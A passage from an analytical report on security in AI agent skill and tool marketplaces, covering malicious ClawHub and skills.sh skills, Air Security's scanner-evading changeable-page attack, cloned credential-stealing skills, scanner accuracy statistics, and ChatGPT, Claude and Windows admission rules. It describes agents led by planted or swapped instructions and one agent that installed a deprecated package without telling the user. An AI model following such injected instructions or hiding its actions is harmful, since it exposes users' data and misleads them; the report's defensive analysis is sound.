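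The last skill, letssendit, had many users' agents send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet. He would buy some of a new token for himself at the lowest price, then use the pooled money to launch it. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for public interest and push the price up, allowing him to sell at a profit.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that published them. Unit 42 did not say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that malicious skills kept getting through but not how often. Palo Alto Networks also stands to gain from reports of malicious skills, since it sells security products, now including Koi's.

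### The marketplace after the boom

New listings peaked in March and fell sharply by May. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 skills on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, and 1,601 skills disappeared from the list between those dates. The June total is lower than the one Koc and colleagues gave for 31 May, so either ClawHub had removed some skills or the two teams counted differently.

Few users leave public feedback on the skills they install. In June, 77.9% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% contained text suggesting at least one sensitive ability, most often running commands or using the network. Those abilities are normal for useful skills, so they don't indicate an attack.

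Outsiders can also see less of ClawHub than they could in March. By June, the public archive of skill files on GitHub had become inaccessible, and ClawHub had stopped showing the text of users' comments. Closing the archive may have improved security, because McCarty had found in February that most of the malicious skills were still available there. But it removed the easiest way for independent researchers to check the operators' work.

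By September, the site had separate sections for skills, plugins and official listings. ClawHub's *RADAAR* listing describes a plugin that offers 94 tools for managing social media and forwards every request to its developer's MCP server. A scan of the plugin's files does not cover that server.

### Costs to attackers and to newcomers

The one-week rule delays an honest newcomer by at most a week. It delayed the attackers by about as long, or not at all if they took over older accounts, and after that a single account could publish hundreds of skills. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have hindered the attackers much more than honest newcomers, few of whom have 300 skills to publish.

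The attacker could easily undo the removal of a single skill. Banning his account hinders him more, because he then has to prepare or steal another one. The reporting feature can work faster than either measure, but four accounts are enough to hide an honest competitor's skill, and a developer with few users may have nobody to defend her.

Scanning mainly hindered attackers who put recognizable malware in the skill itself. Many attackers had already moved their malware to outside websites, and the TradingView skills suggest that they could continue with fairly small changes. The 0.3% malicious share in May doesn't prove that scanning worked, because it comes from ClawHub's own automatic verdicts rather than an audit like Koi's in February.

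Honest developers bear more of the burden of the warnings. In May, more than a third of the marketplace's skills had a "suspicious" verdict, including a Roku controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer. That warning was reasonable, because the skill could accept commands through Telegram and its documentation did not make this clear. Users who know the maintainer may trust him anyway, but a newcomer with no stars or comments has no reputation to offset a warning. Users may also start to ignore warnings this common.

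Of these measures, reserving official names provides the most protection for the least loss of openness. It stops attackers from publishing as "@OpenClaw/" while letting newcomers publish under their own names without approval. However, it does not block similar names, such as "clawhubb" and the other misspellings that attackers used in February.

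## Tests of security scanners on agent skills

Marketplaces such as ClawHub use automated scanners because developers upload more skills than people can read. In June 2026, Air Security, which later exposed the Plugin4Shell flaw, got its own skill past every scanner it tried. According to The Hacker News (2026), these included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that check listings on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. The skill did no damage, but Air Security could change what agents did with it at any time without editing it.

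### A clean skill that pointed to a changeable page

The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page for a business using Stitch, Google's design tool. Its setup instructions sent the agent to documentation on an outside website owned by Air Security. At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, Air Security replaced the page. Agents that followed the new version ran a small program that sent the user's email address to Air Security.

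The scanners correctly assessed the files they examined. But a scanner reads a skill once, while an agent reads the skill and any page it links to every time somebody uses it, so the scan misses any changes made in between. Programmers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason.

Air Security also used the reputation of a GitHub collection, which had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted the skill a few days after Air Security submitted it, and users then saw the collection's stars, which nobody had given to this skill. An Instagram advertisement brought in marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to inspect the files.

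Others have confirmed much of this. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and its review on GitHub and found the skill still available there in September. Three weeks before Air Security's report, Trail of Bits separately got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

Air Security is the only source for the claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, that some belonged to corporate accounts, and that the company could have taken full control of every agent. The company sells its own marketplace and filter, so it gains if people distrust free scanners. In September it announced $50 million in funding, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*. The weakness in the scanners does not depend on how many agents the skill reached.

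A marketplace could ban outside links, but many legitimate skills include them. Hoppe notes that telling an agent to consult the current documentation is good practice for a new product whose details keep changing.

### Cloned skills that turned harmful on skills.sh

Within weeks, a criminal exploited the same gap. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the whole project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a very similar name. The copied skills first appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026 with clean files. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to download a program that steals passwords and login keys. The skills ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

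The skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for agents, noticed them on 1 August and reported them to Vercel and GitHub. Both companies removed the material within 12 hours. Users who had already installed the skills still had to delete their copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

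By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. The total counts each skill separately, so a user who installed six would add six. It also includes installs from before the skills became harmful, and even after a harmful install, the malware still had to run to steal anything. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The packages contained the data-stealing code, whereas the skills only told the agent where to get it. PyPI also had people checking new packages and reporting what they found. On skills.sh, nobody reported the malicious skills until Zenity Labs ran a batch of skills in a closed environment and watched what they did.

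For users, this was impersonation followed by a rug pull, much like the Postmark package. Because the attacker changed the skill's own files, a hash check would have detected the change, and skills.sh could have scanned the new version before offering it. Neither measure would have detected Air Security's change, which was made to a page outside the skill.

### How much the scanners catch

A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both are needed to judge its accuracy, because a scanner that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

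*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested three free scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. The scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more benign ones when the researchers switched on its optional language model. They used a small model, Qwen3 8B, so a stronger one might do better. The other two scanners, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor and the pattern-matching tool YARA, do not specialise in skills.

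They also built a system that runs each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, records what happens and gives the record to a larger language model. Given only the skills' contents, the model caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 benign ones. With the sandbox records, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding pattern-matching results raised the number caught to 68, still with five false alarms.

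*Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) reports a test of security scanners on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills. Aguara did moderately well at both detecting the malicious skills and passing the benign ones. One scanner that relied on a language model's judgement flagged almost every skill. ClawHub's ClawScan flagged fewer skills and had a low detection rate.

SkillFortify's developers tested their own scanner and reported much better results in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

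| Scanner | Who tested it | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Cisco with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| YARA | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 (91%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Truong-Le and colleagues | 26 of 80 (33%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
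| Sandbox system | Truong-Le and colleagues, its developers | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Aguara | *Runtime Skill Audit* | 64% of 50 | 14% of 50 |
| SkillFortify | Its developers | 250 of 270 (93%) | 0 of 270 (0%) |

Cisco's false-alarm rate may look worse here than it would in practice. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if the scanner raised even one alert, while a marketplace might act only on serious alerts. They also took two-thirds of the benign skills in their full collection from a public list without checking it for malware, so a few of the alerts counted as false may have been correct.

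SkillFortify had a perfect record on benign skills because its developers generated the samples to be harmless. They acknowledge that real skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested SkillFortify and four other scanners on 36 tampered skills whose harmful instructions were in pictures. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of them, and most of the alerts concerned material that was also in the clean versions. These scanners mainly read text and code, so a high score on written attacks is weak evidence of how well they handle other kinds.

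The developers of another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, report similarly strong results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes their benchmark of 5,520 cases, on which the scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills when paired with the best language models. False alarms varied considerably between models.

Tests on larger collections of skills support the less favorable results. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Detectors trained on examples caught most malicious skills but also flagged many unfamiliar benign ones. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more malicious skills.

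Scanners also disagree about which skills are dangerous. *Context Matters* (2026) compares the results of five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least two scanners flagged 2,370 of the skills, but all five flagged only 33. If 2% of the 27,111 skills were malicious (about 540), a marketplace that blocked a skill only when all five scanners flagged it would miss at least 94% of the malicious ones. A marketplace that blocked a skill when any scanner flagged it would block far more legitimate skills.

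Scanners for MCP servers face the same difficulty. When Kraishan checked his registry scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were correct.

### Why most flags can fall on honest developers

Most of the flags raised by a scanner with much better figures than most of these would still be false alarms. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 2% are malicious, close to the 1.9% Snyk confirmed in early February. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

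- Of the 200 malicious skills, it flags 190 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,800 honest skills, it flags 490.
- That makes 680 flags, and 490 of them, or 72%, fall on honest developers.

Honest skills outnumber malicious ones by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the malicious ones. If *q* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

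share of flags on honest developers = (1 − *q*)*f* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

The scanner in the example would need a false-alarm rate of 1.9% for half its flags to be correct, and about 0.2% for nine in ten.

The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same imaginary marketplace.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 200 | Honest skills flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags on honest developers |
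|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| Sandbox system | 170 | about 820 | 83% |
| Aguara | 128 | about 1,370 | 91% |
| Cisco, default settings | about 183 | 5,390 | 97% |

These projections are rough because the researchers' samples may not resemble a real marketplace and some are small. The sandbox system raised five false alarms in 60 skills, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%, which would mean flagging about 350 to 1,800 benign skills.

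The share of flags that fall on honest developers also rises as malicious skills become rarer, even if the scanner doesn't change. If 17% of skills are malicious, as Bitdefender reported for early February, 20% of the illustrative scanner's flags would fall on honest developers. At 0.3%, the share that ClawHub's own review rated malicious in May, 95% would.

### Automatic blocking, human review and appeals

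If the imaginary marketplace automatically blocked every flagged skill, the share of malicious skills among those still available would fall from one in 50 to about one in 930. But the marketplace would also remove 490 honest developers' listings in order to block 190 malicious skills.

The safety gain would also shrink once attackers adapted. An attacker can run a free scanner privately and keep changing a skill until it passes. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers the odds, but the attacker can also learn from each failure. Honest developers who don't expect a problem have no reason to test their skills this way, so honest skills could make up a growing share of those blocked.

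The Snyk scan that confirmed 76 malicious skills also found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4% of the total. A marketplace that blocked all 534 would mostly be penalising developers for weaknesses in their skills, which may deserve a warning or a request for a fix instead.

Having people review the flagged skills is better than blocking them all automatically. At half an hour per skill, one person working full-time could review the 680 flagged skills in about eight and a half weeks, while reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly two and a half years. If reviewers judged 95% of the flagged skills correctly, about 25 honest developers would remain blocked instead of 490, but reviewers would wrongly clear about 10 malicious skills, in addition to the 10 that the scanner missed.

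In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two reviewers with three and five years of security experience examined flagged skills. They agreed on 158, judging 131 malicious and 27 false alarms. So 83% of those flags were correct, compared with 28% in the illustration. If malicious skills were equally rare in both, the real false-alarm rate must have been well below 5%. But the 83% excludes skills the reviewers disagreed on, which a marketplace would also have to judge.

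Appeals are less work for the marketplace because it reviews only the cases developers bring. If half of the 490 honest developers appealed and all of them won, 245 would still be blocked. A company that sells its skill would probably appeal, while a hobbyist might give up. An attacker can also appeal, or upload the skill again under another name, as one did on ClawHub within a day.

For an appeal to be fair, the developer must know why the scanner flagged her skill, so she can correct the problem or defend the code. The explanation also helps an attacker get the next version past the scanner. If the scanner is open source, though, its rules are already public, so withholding the explanation mainly hurts honest developers.

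Mistakenly holding a new skill for review delays its developer by a few days, but mistakenly removing an established one can also disrupt the work of people who rely on it. A marketplace could therefore hold flagged new skills and leave flagged established ones up with a warning while someone checks them. Most of the delay would then fall on new skills, but the cloned Paperclip skills would have stayed available during review once they had gathered enough installs.

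### Checks at the moment of use

Better scanning at publication would not have caught the change to Air Security's page, which came later. Running the skill in a sandbox before the change would not have helped either, because the agent would have found the real Stitch documentation. A clean sandbox run doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Truong-Le and colleagues also note that their own system's sandbox may never trigger a skill's harmful behaviour.

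A marketplace could require developers to put all instructions inside the skill, so that a scan and a hash would cover them. Anyone could still publish, but the documentation would go out of date whenever the outside product changed, and developers would have to submit a new version each time.

Host applications can instead check what the agent is about to do. When Air Security's page changed, the agent had to download a program and run it, and the application could have blocked that step or asked the user first. This works whether the instructions were harmful from the start or became harmful later. However, legitimate skills also download programs and use passwords, so this check can raise false alarms too, and at every action rather than once per skill. If an agent took 500 actions a day and a filter wrongly stopped 1% of them, the user would face five needless interruptions a day and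 might start approving everything.

Such a filter lets anyone publish, but its operator still has power over developers. A rule that allowed downloads only from well-known websites would block an honest new developer's documentation while allowing Google's. Limiting what the agent can access avoids the need to judge which developers to trust. If the agent that builds a web page has no access to the user's login keys, it cannot leak them, whoever wrote the skill.

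## The ChatGPT and Claude directories: review by the assistant's owner

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of outside tools for their own assistant. The company reviewing a tool therefore also makes the model that will use it, and may offer a similar function itself. OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which contain skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. OpenAI used to call them apps, and many people still do. Anthropic's directory mainly lists connectors, its name for MCP servers that Claude can use over the internet.

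### How a plugin gets into ChatGPT

If the developer of the weather server wants ChatGPT users to find it, she first has to prove who she is. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* calls for individual verification to publish under her own name and business verification to publish under a company's, and OpenAI rejects plugins with unverified names. She then uploads the plugin and places a code on her server's domain to show that she controls it, as OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains. The publisher of the fake Postmark package could not have placed a code on Postmark's domain.

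OpenAI next scans the server and imports the tools' names, descriptions, inputs and labels. Each tool needs three labels, stating whether it only reads data, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the public internet or other open-ended destinations. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also require a public privacy policy that covers what data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long the developer keeps it. A tool may request only the data it needs, and never passwords, card details or protected health records. OpenAI also advises against requesting a city from the model, because ChatGPT can supply a rough location under its own privacy controls. The weather tool in the MCP specification takes a city name, which would go against that advice.

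The developer submits a video, five test requests the plugin should handle, three it should decline, and a demo account that doesn't need a texted code to log in. OpenAI writes that it "may" use automated scans or manual reviews, so it doesn't promise that a person will look at every plugin. It commonly refuses plugins because of a failed login, wrong results, a label that doesn't match the tool's behaviour, or personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. The guidelines also exclude plugins that carry advertising, transfer money, sell digital goods, or mainly serve as unofficial connections to someone else's service.

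If a plugin fails review, the developer can fix it and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. After approval, the developer decides when to publish. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", though the developer can appeal a removal too.

### How a connector gets into Claude's directory

Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, though in a Team or Enterprise organization only an Owner can. Anthropic charges no fee, but it requires developers to own or control the services their connectors use, or to have permission to pass requests on to them. It does not ask for technical proof that they control the domain, although the official MCP Registry, which does not review content, requires this of anyone who publishes under a domain name.

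Every tool needs a title and a label that marks it as read-only or destructive. Anthropic uses these labels to let Claude run read-only tools without confirmation and to make it always ask the user before running destructive ones. A false "read-only" label could let a destructive tool run without the user's permission. Developers must also put reading and writing in separate tools, since no single label would be accurate for both. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels.

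Developers state on the submission form whether they own the underlying service and whether the connector handles personal health data. They also have to accept seven policy statements and confirm that they have tried every tool themselves. Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. A person reviews only some submissions.

Connectors get the higher label, "Verified", after a slower review in which people test each tool. Developers can't apply for it. An automatic process picks out connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users and may send them for review.

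Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools, contain hidden instructions, or send Claude to outside sources for instructions on how to behave. The rule on outside sources would cover a changeable page like the one Air Security used, but a scanner would have to distinguish a link to such a page from an ordinary link to documentation. Anthropic also excludes advertising, money transfers and most tools that generate images, video or audio with AI.

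Anthropic can refuse or remove a connector for any reason, and its terms include no right of appeal. However, reviewers give feedback when they request changes, and developers can escalate a case by email.

### What happens when a listed tool changes

OpenAI has recently relaxed its review of updates. In 2026, a developer called jbrodriguez learned on OpenAI's forum, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, that a changed tool description needed a new submission and approval. OpenAI now scans each published server daily and automatically approves changes that pass. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes, and a changed tool keeps its old description until the change passes.

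This partly protects users from a rug pull like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the new description would have to pass a scan before the model read it. A developer who thinks the scan is wrong can ask the review team to reconsider, but automatic updates to her server pause during the appeal.

OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's definition but not of the server's code, and changes to the code take effect immediately. If a remote mail server started sending blind copies to an outsider, as postmark-mcp did, its definition could stay the same, and the daily comparison would miss the change.

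A developer who moves her server to a different host has to submit a new plugin for review. This requirement addresses a weakness in the MCP Registry, where a thief with a stolen login can redirect an entry just as its owner can. It would not stop an attacker who bought the server's expired domain, because the address would stay the same.

On Claude, developers can change a connector's tools without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that Claude would pick up the new tools on its next connection and that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version of the page no longer has that sentence but still lets developers change tools this way. Anthropic's policy mentions ongoing reviews but gives no schedule. A reviewer must approve changes to the tool names shown in the directory, but not changes to the tools on the server.

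Anthropic checks plugins in Claude's directory more strictly, scanning each new version of their files and offering the old version until the new one passes. Like ClawHub's scans, these scans do not cover what a remote server does later.

### What the companies promise about security

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* said that a Verified connector had passed a review for "quality and security". The current page describes a test of quality and compatibility and adds that verification "isn't a security audit". Anthropic also warns that the developer can change a Verified connector's tools after the review. The newer wording more accurately describes what a functional test can establish, but a user who sees only the checkmark may still assume that the connector is safe.

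OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI has reviewed the apps in its approved list, but that companies are responsible for checking that any app is suitable for their organization. Anthropic's terms limit its responsibility further. Anthropic has no obligation to monitor a listed tool, and the developer must protect Anthropic from legal claims that arise from the tool.

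### The case for letting the owner decide

Most people who connect a calendar to an assistant can't read code, and a remote server's code may not be available to them, so someone else has to judge the tool for them. A review by the assistant's owner can at least establish that the tool works, that its description is reasonable and, on ChatGPT, who published it. Users also know which company to complain to, whereas a user of an open registry may have to deal with the registry, a package host and an unknown developer.

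Removing a tool from these directories can also be more effective than removing a package from npm. After phanpak deleted postmark-mcp from npm, installed copies kept blind-copying emails. ChatGPT calls a plugin's tools through OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI can make the plugin unavailable everywhere at once. The effect of removal is less clear for Claude. According to its documentation, when a listed connector moves to a new address, existing connections to the old one continue as custom connectors. So removing a listing might leave some connections working unless Anthropic also blocks the server.

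Unlike a registry, the owner also controls what happens when the agent acts. It can show a confirmation box, or block an especially dangerous call even if the review missed the problem.

These are good reasons for the owner to check tools, but weaker reasons for it to be the only one allowed to check them. The owner is also accountable mostly through its reputation, since the terms shift much of the legal risk to developers. Neither company commits to a deadline for acting on a user's report.

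### Adding a server that nobody has reviewed

Users of both assistants can bypass the directory by entering a server's address themselves. Anthropic allows this on every Claude plan, according to *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about what access Pro users get. Its help page describes read access only, while *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes read and write access for both Plus and Pro users.

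| Plan | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Not listed on either page | One custom connector |
| Individual paid | Pro on both pages, Plus on one | Yes |
| Business or Team | Admins and owners add the server | An Owner adds it, then members connect |
| Enterprise | Admins, owners and members they authorize | An Owner adds it, then members connect |

ChatGPT users must accept a warning for each server they add. In a company workspace, OpenAI stores a fixed snapshot of the approved tools, and an administrator has to accept later changes. New actions are off by default, and the administrator can see what has changed in existing ones. However, OpenAI does not notify the administrator when a server needs another review, so a tool may stop working for employees before anybody knows why.

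With these options, neither company can shut a developer out completely. Still, a user has to know that the server exists, find its address and accept that nobody has checked it. A developer with existing customers can send them the address, but a newcomer depends more on the directory to be discovered.

Custom servers also limit how much review can improve safety. OpenAI allows them in the same conversation as directory tools, so an unreviewed server could still shadow a reviewed mail tool.

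### How many tools the directories list

In April 2026, Modern Retail's *Retailers are rushing to build AI apps* cited the tracking site AppDiscoverability.com's count of almost 900 ChatGPT apps and 353 Claude connectors. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 Claude connectors on 19 June. OpenAI gave only a rough figure for ChatGPT in May, telling the Wall Street Journal that hundreds of apps were live and new ones were launching every day. These numbers may now be well out of date, particularly for Claude, where a submission that passes the scan gets a Community listing by default.

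The official MCP Registry had 21,643 servers in August. The difference doesn't measure how many tools review kept out, because the registry accepts duplicates and poor-quality servers, and it includes many that run on the user's own machine, which Claude's directory accepts only as part of a plugin. Both directories also restrict connections to other people's services, so ten hobbyists who each write a server for the same product could have ten registry entries and no directory listing. Some developers may never have applied to the directories.

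There is better evidence that approval was slowing growth at OpenAI. The company opened its directory to submissions in December 2025, as announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. More than 500 of the almost 900 apps counted in April had appeared that month. Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the surge partly to OpenAI's recently streamlined approval process. Companies were also rushing to match their competitors, which probably contributed.

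### Waiting, unclear refusals and empty shop windows

Some developers waited a long time for review. In a forum thread under OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, one asked whether approval still took 60 to 90 days, and an OpenAI employee replied that the company knew this was "a huge point of frustration". Another had received four rejections for the same app and waited one to two weeks each time, for a total of one to two months, not counting the time spent on fixes.

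The refusals often did not identify the problem. Developers learned that a label was wrong but not which tool it was on. One reported that his tests all passed and that his server's logs showed no sign of OpenAI's reviewers testing it. Others followed the official advice to reply to the rejection email, but their replies bounced. OpenAI fixed the email system and made errors clearer in the submission form.

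People with problems are more likely to post in such a thread, so it can't show how common these experiences were. But Modern Retail cites a Bloomberg report of similar complaints about a tedious approval process. OpenAI's current portal shows automated findings for each tool before submission, which should remove some of the guesswork. The company still doesn't estimate how long a review will take, and it refuses requests to speed one up.

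Approval brings a plugin little visibility. A plugin appears on the main pages of ChatGPT's directory only if OpenAI selects it for "enhanced distribution", based on its usefulness and users' satisfaction. Developers cannot ask for this, and OpenAI expects few plugins to get it at launch. Users reach the others through a direct link or by searching for them by name. Josh Weisberg, head of AI at Zillow, called discoverability a top challenge, according to Mint. Dimitri Ewald, whose company builds such apps, told Modern Retail that many people did not know the apps existed and that the apps led to few purchases.

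Claude's directory ranks connectors by how many accounts sent the server any MCP message in the past 30 days, including accounts that failed to sign in. The ranking therefore favours connectors that people already know and does not measure whether they work well. A listing can still be valuable. Zullo wrote in *Manufact is now a Claude connector* that signups at his company rose more than tenfold in the days after its connector appeared, but he was promoting his own product and gave no underlying numbers.

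Companies also worry about losing contact with their customers. Little Caesars lets people plan a pizza order in ChatGPT but has them pay on its own site or app, to keep the customer relationship and purchase data. By May, Wyndham Hotels had received none of the usage figures it wanted from OpenAI. Anthropic now gives developers figures on usage and errors.

For software companies, OpenAI's sales rules may matter more. A plugin can't sell a subscription or link to a page where users buy one. It can only explain that a feature needs a different plan. Developers also can't offer a worse version in ChatGPT than on their own websites, or charge ChatGPT users extra to cover the cost of serving them.

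### Suggestions in conversation, and how an owner could favour itself

The directory's pages would matter less if the assistant suggested tools itself. Claude already does this, and it can suggest any connector in its directory. Mint reported in May that OpenAI was testing ways to bring apps into conversations without the user naming them, and OpenAI now lists "proactive suggestions" as a form of enhanced distribution. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tools that run continuously on 29 September, as part of an effort to turn ChatGPT into an app store for AI where companies such as Adobe offer their software.

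This would help a good tool that nobody has heard of, but it would also increase the owner's power. Suppose an assistant's owner starts its own hotel-booking service. It could favour that service in several ways:

- It could refuse competing tools. OpenAI already expects plugins to offer something that its products do not do natively, so a new built-in feature could put an existing plugin at odds with the rules.
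- It could suggest its own service first, or leave competitors out of the suggestions.
- It could train or instruct the model to prefer the built-in service. The directories' rules ban outside developers from manipulating the model's choice of tools, but they apply to listed tools and not to what the owner builds into its assistant.
- It could learn from competitors' traffic. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its telemetry included the data sent to a connector's tools and the responses. Such information could show the owner which services are worth copying.

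The user would find this hard to notice. If she asks for a hotel and gets a suitable one, she won't know which other services the model could have used.

No developer whose complaint is described here accuses OpenAI or Anthropic of refusing or demoting a tool to protect a competing product. The clearest example of unequal treatment is in OpenAI's payment rules. Developers must normally send buyers to their own websites and can't embed another company's checkout in a plugin, while OpenAI's Instant Checkout is available to selected partners. A plausible security reason for this restriction is that a fake payment form inside a trusted assistant could collect card numbers. The restriction still gives OpenAI's own payment service a place in the assistant that competitors can't have, although people involved told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout had failed to drive sales.

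OpenAI also reserves some technical options, such as a separate server address for each customer, for developers with whom it has an established relationship. Anthropic calls its directory "a level playing field" with one review process and no recommendation of one connector over another. That is hard to reconcile with suggesting connectors in conversation, unless Anthropic means only that its staff do not choose favourites. Anthropic's Verified label also unlocks features that Community connectors lack, including embedded websites.

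A researcher could test for self-preference by offering a model two equivalent tools, one from the assistant's owner and one from an outsider, then swapping their names and descriptions. If the model chose the owner's tool more often regardless of the description, that would suggest a bias, though the reason may be that the training text mentions the owner's product more often. Testing for bias in admission would require the number of refusals and the reasons for them, including how often the directory refused tools that compete with the owner's products.

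Competition between assistants gives developers some protection. The same MCP server can work with both, and OpenAI publishes a guide for developers who want to bring a Claude plugin to ChatGPT. A developer whom one company treats badly can move to the other without starting again, but she loses access to users who stay with the first assistant. Competition law may also limit how a very large platform treats rivals.

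### When the model remembers an old name

A coding agent can select a tool without consulting either directory. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* described research by Glow Labs on how agents handle vague requests from programmers, such as "set up a GitHub MCP". The agent has to turn this into a package name, and may take one from the model's training data.

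Glow Labs examined records of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have supplied the old name from the model's memory. In the other 2%, the user had asked for it. Because the sample included only sessions with abandoned servers, the 98% does not measure how often agents make this mistake overall.

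In one case, the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic, which the maintainers had archived in May 2025, over the server GitHub itself maintains. Outdated memory explains this better than favouritism towards Anthropic, because Glow Labs found the same pattern with models from OpenAI and xAI. The effect on competition can still be similar, because a new developer's tool is missing from the model's memory however good it is.

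The researchers found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that agents use to control a web browser. It lets planted text make the agent run any program on the computer, even if the user approved only web browsing. The maintainers confirmed they would not fix the archived code. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws.

The abandoned packages had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm after July 2025, which shows that a notice on an archived project had not stopped its use. The total includes automated downloads and repeat installations, so it does not measure how many people used the packages or how many mistakes agents made.

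A check before installation may not be enough either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a message that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow suggests that the makers of coding agents refuse such packages or warn the user. He also recommends checks by security companies, and he works for one. Retraining every model whenever a package goes out of date would be expensive.

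Removing the packages from npm is difficult because npm's rules protect software that depends on published packages. An owner can normally withdraw an established package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week. OpenAI or Anthropic could drop the same server from its directory at once, but that would not stop an agent from installing it from memory without checking the directory.

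## Windows and company allowlists: admission on the user's own machines

When a coding agent installs an abandoned server from memory, it bypasses any directory that could have rejected the server. But a local server still has to run on someone's computer, where the operating system or the company that owns the computer can block it. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would build such a check into Windows 11.

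### Microsoft's five conditions

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a list on the user's own computer where agents would look for MCP servers. Microsoft calls it a registry, although it planned stricter checks than public registries make. To appear on the list, a server had to meet five conditions:

- Its developer signs the code, so that Windows can check where it came from and block it later if necessary.
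- Its tool definitions cannot change while it runs.
- Its exposed functions undergo security testing.
- It has a package identity that Windows can recognise.
- It declares the privileges it needs.

Every call would pass through a proxy, a Windows program that runs between the host application and the server, applies the rules, and keeps a log. The user would approve each pairing of an application with a tool, and each server would run in isolation where possible.

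Microsoft wrote that the conditions would prevent attacks like tool poisoning. Fixed definitions would make it harder for a server to change its description after approval, as the fact-of-the-day server did. But a developer could sign, package and declare a server whose description contained hidden instructions from the start. Only the security testing might catch that, and Microsoft did not say who would do the testing. The other four conditions are forms of verification, which give Microsoft little basis for refusing a competitor's tool over its quality.

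### What reached Windows users

The public preview followed in November 2025 with a shorter list of criteria. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) lists a signed package, declared capabilities and containment, but no longer lists security testing or fixed tool definitions. However, Microsoft's documentation requires a contained server to include its list of tools in its package. If Windows gives agents that stored list instead of a live one, a developer would need to issue a new package to change a tool's description.

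A contained server runs under its own Windows account, in a separate session. It can use the internet but can't directly reach the user's files, saved credentials or open windows. The security company Origin reverse-engineered the software and reports in *ODR* (2026) that Windows rewrites the server's start command so that the host application launches a Windows program called `odr.exe`. That program identifies the application, checks the policies and then starts the server under the separate account.

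File access is less strict than the original plan suggested. When a server requests access to the user's files, the user grants it to the host application, and every server the application uses can then read them. If she lets a local calendar server open her documents, a local weather server in the same assistant can read them too.

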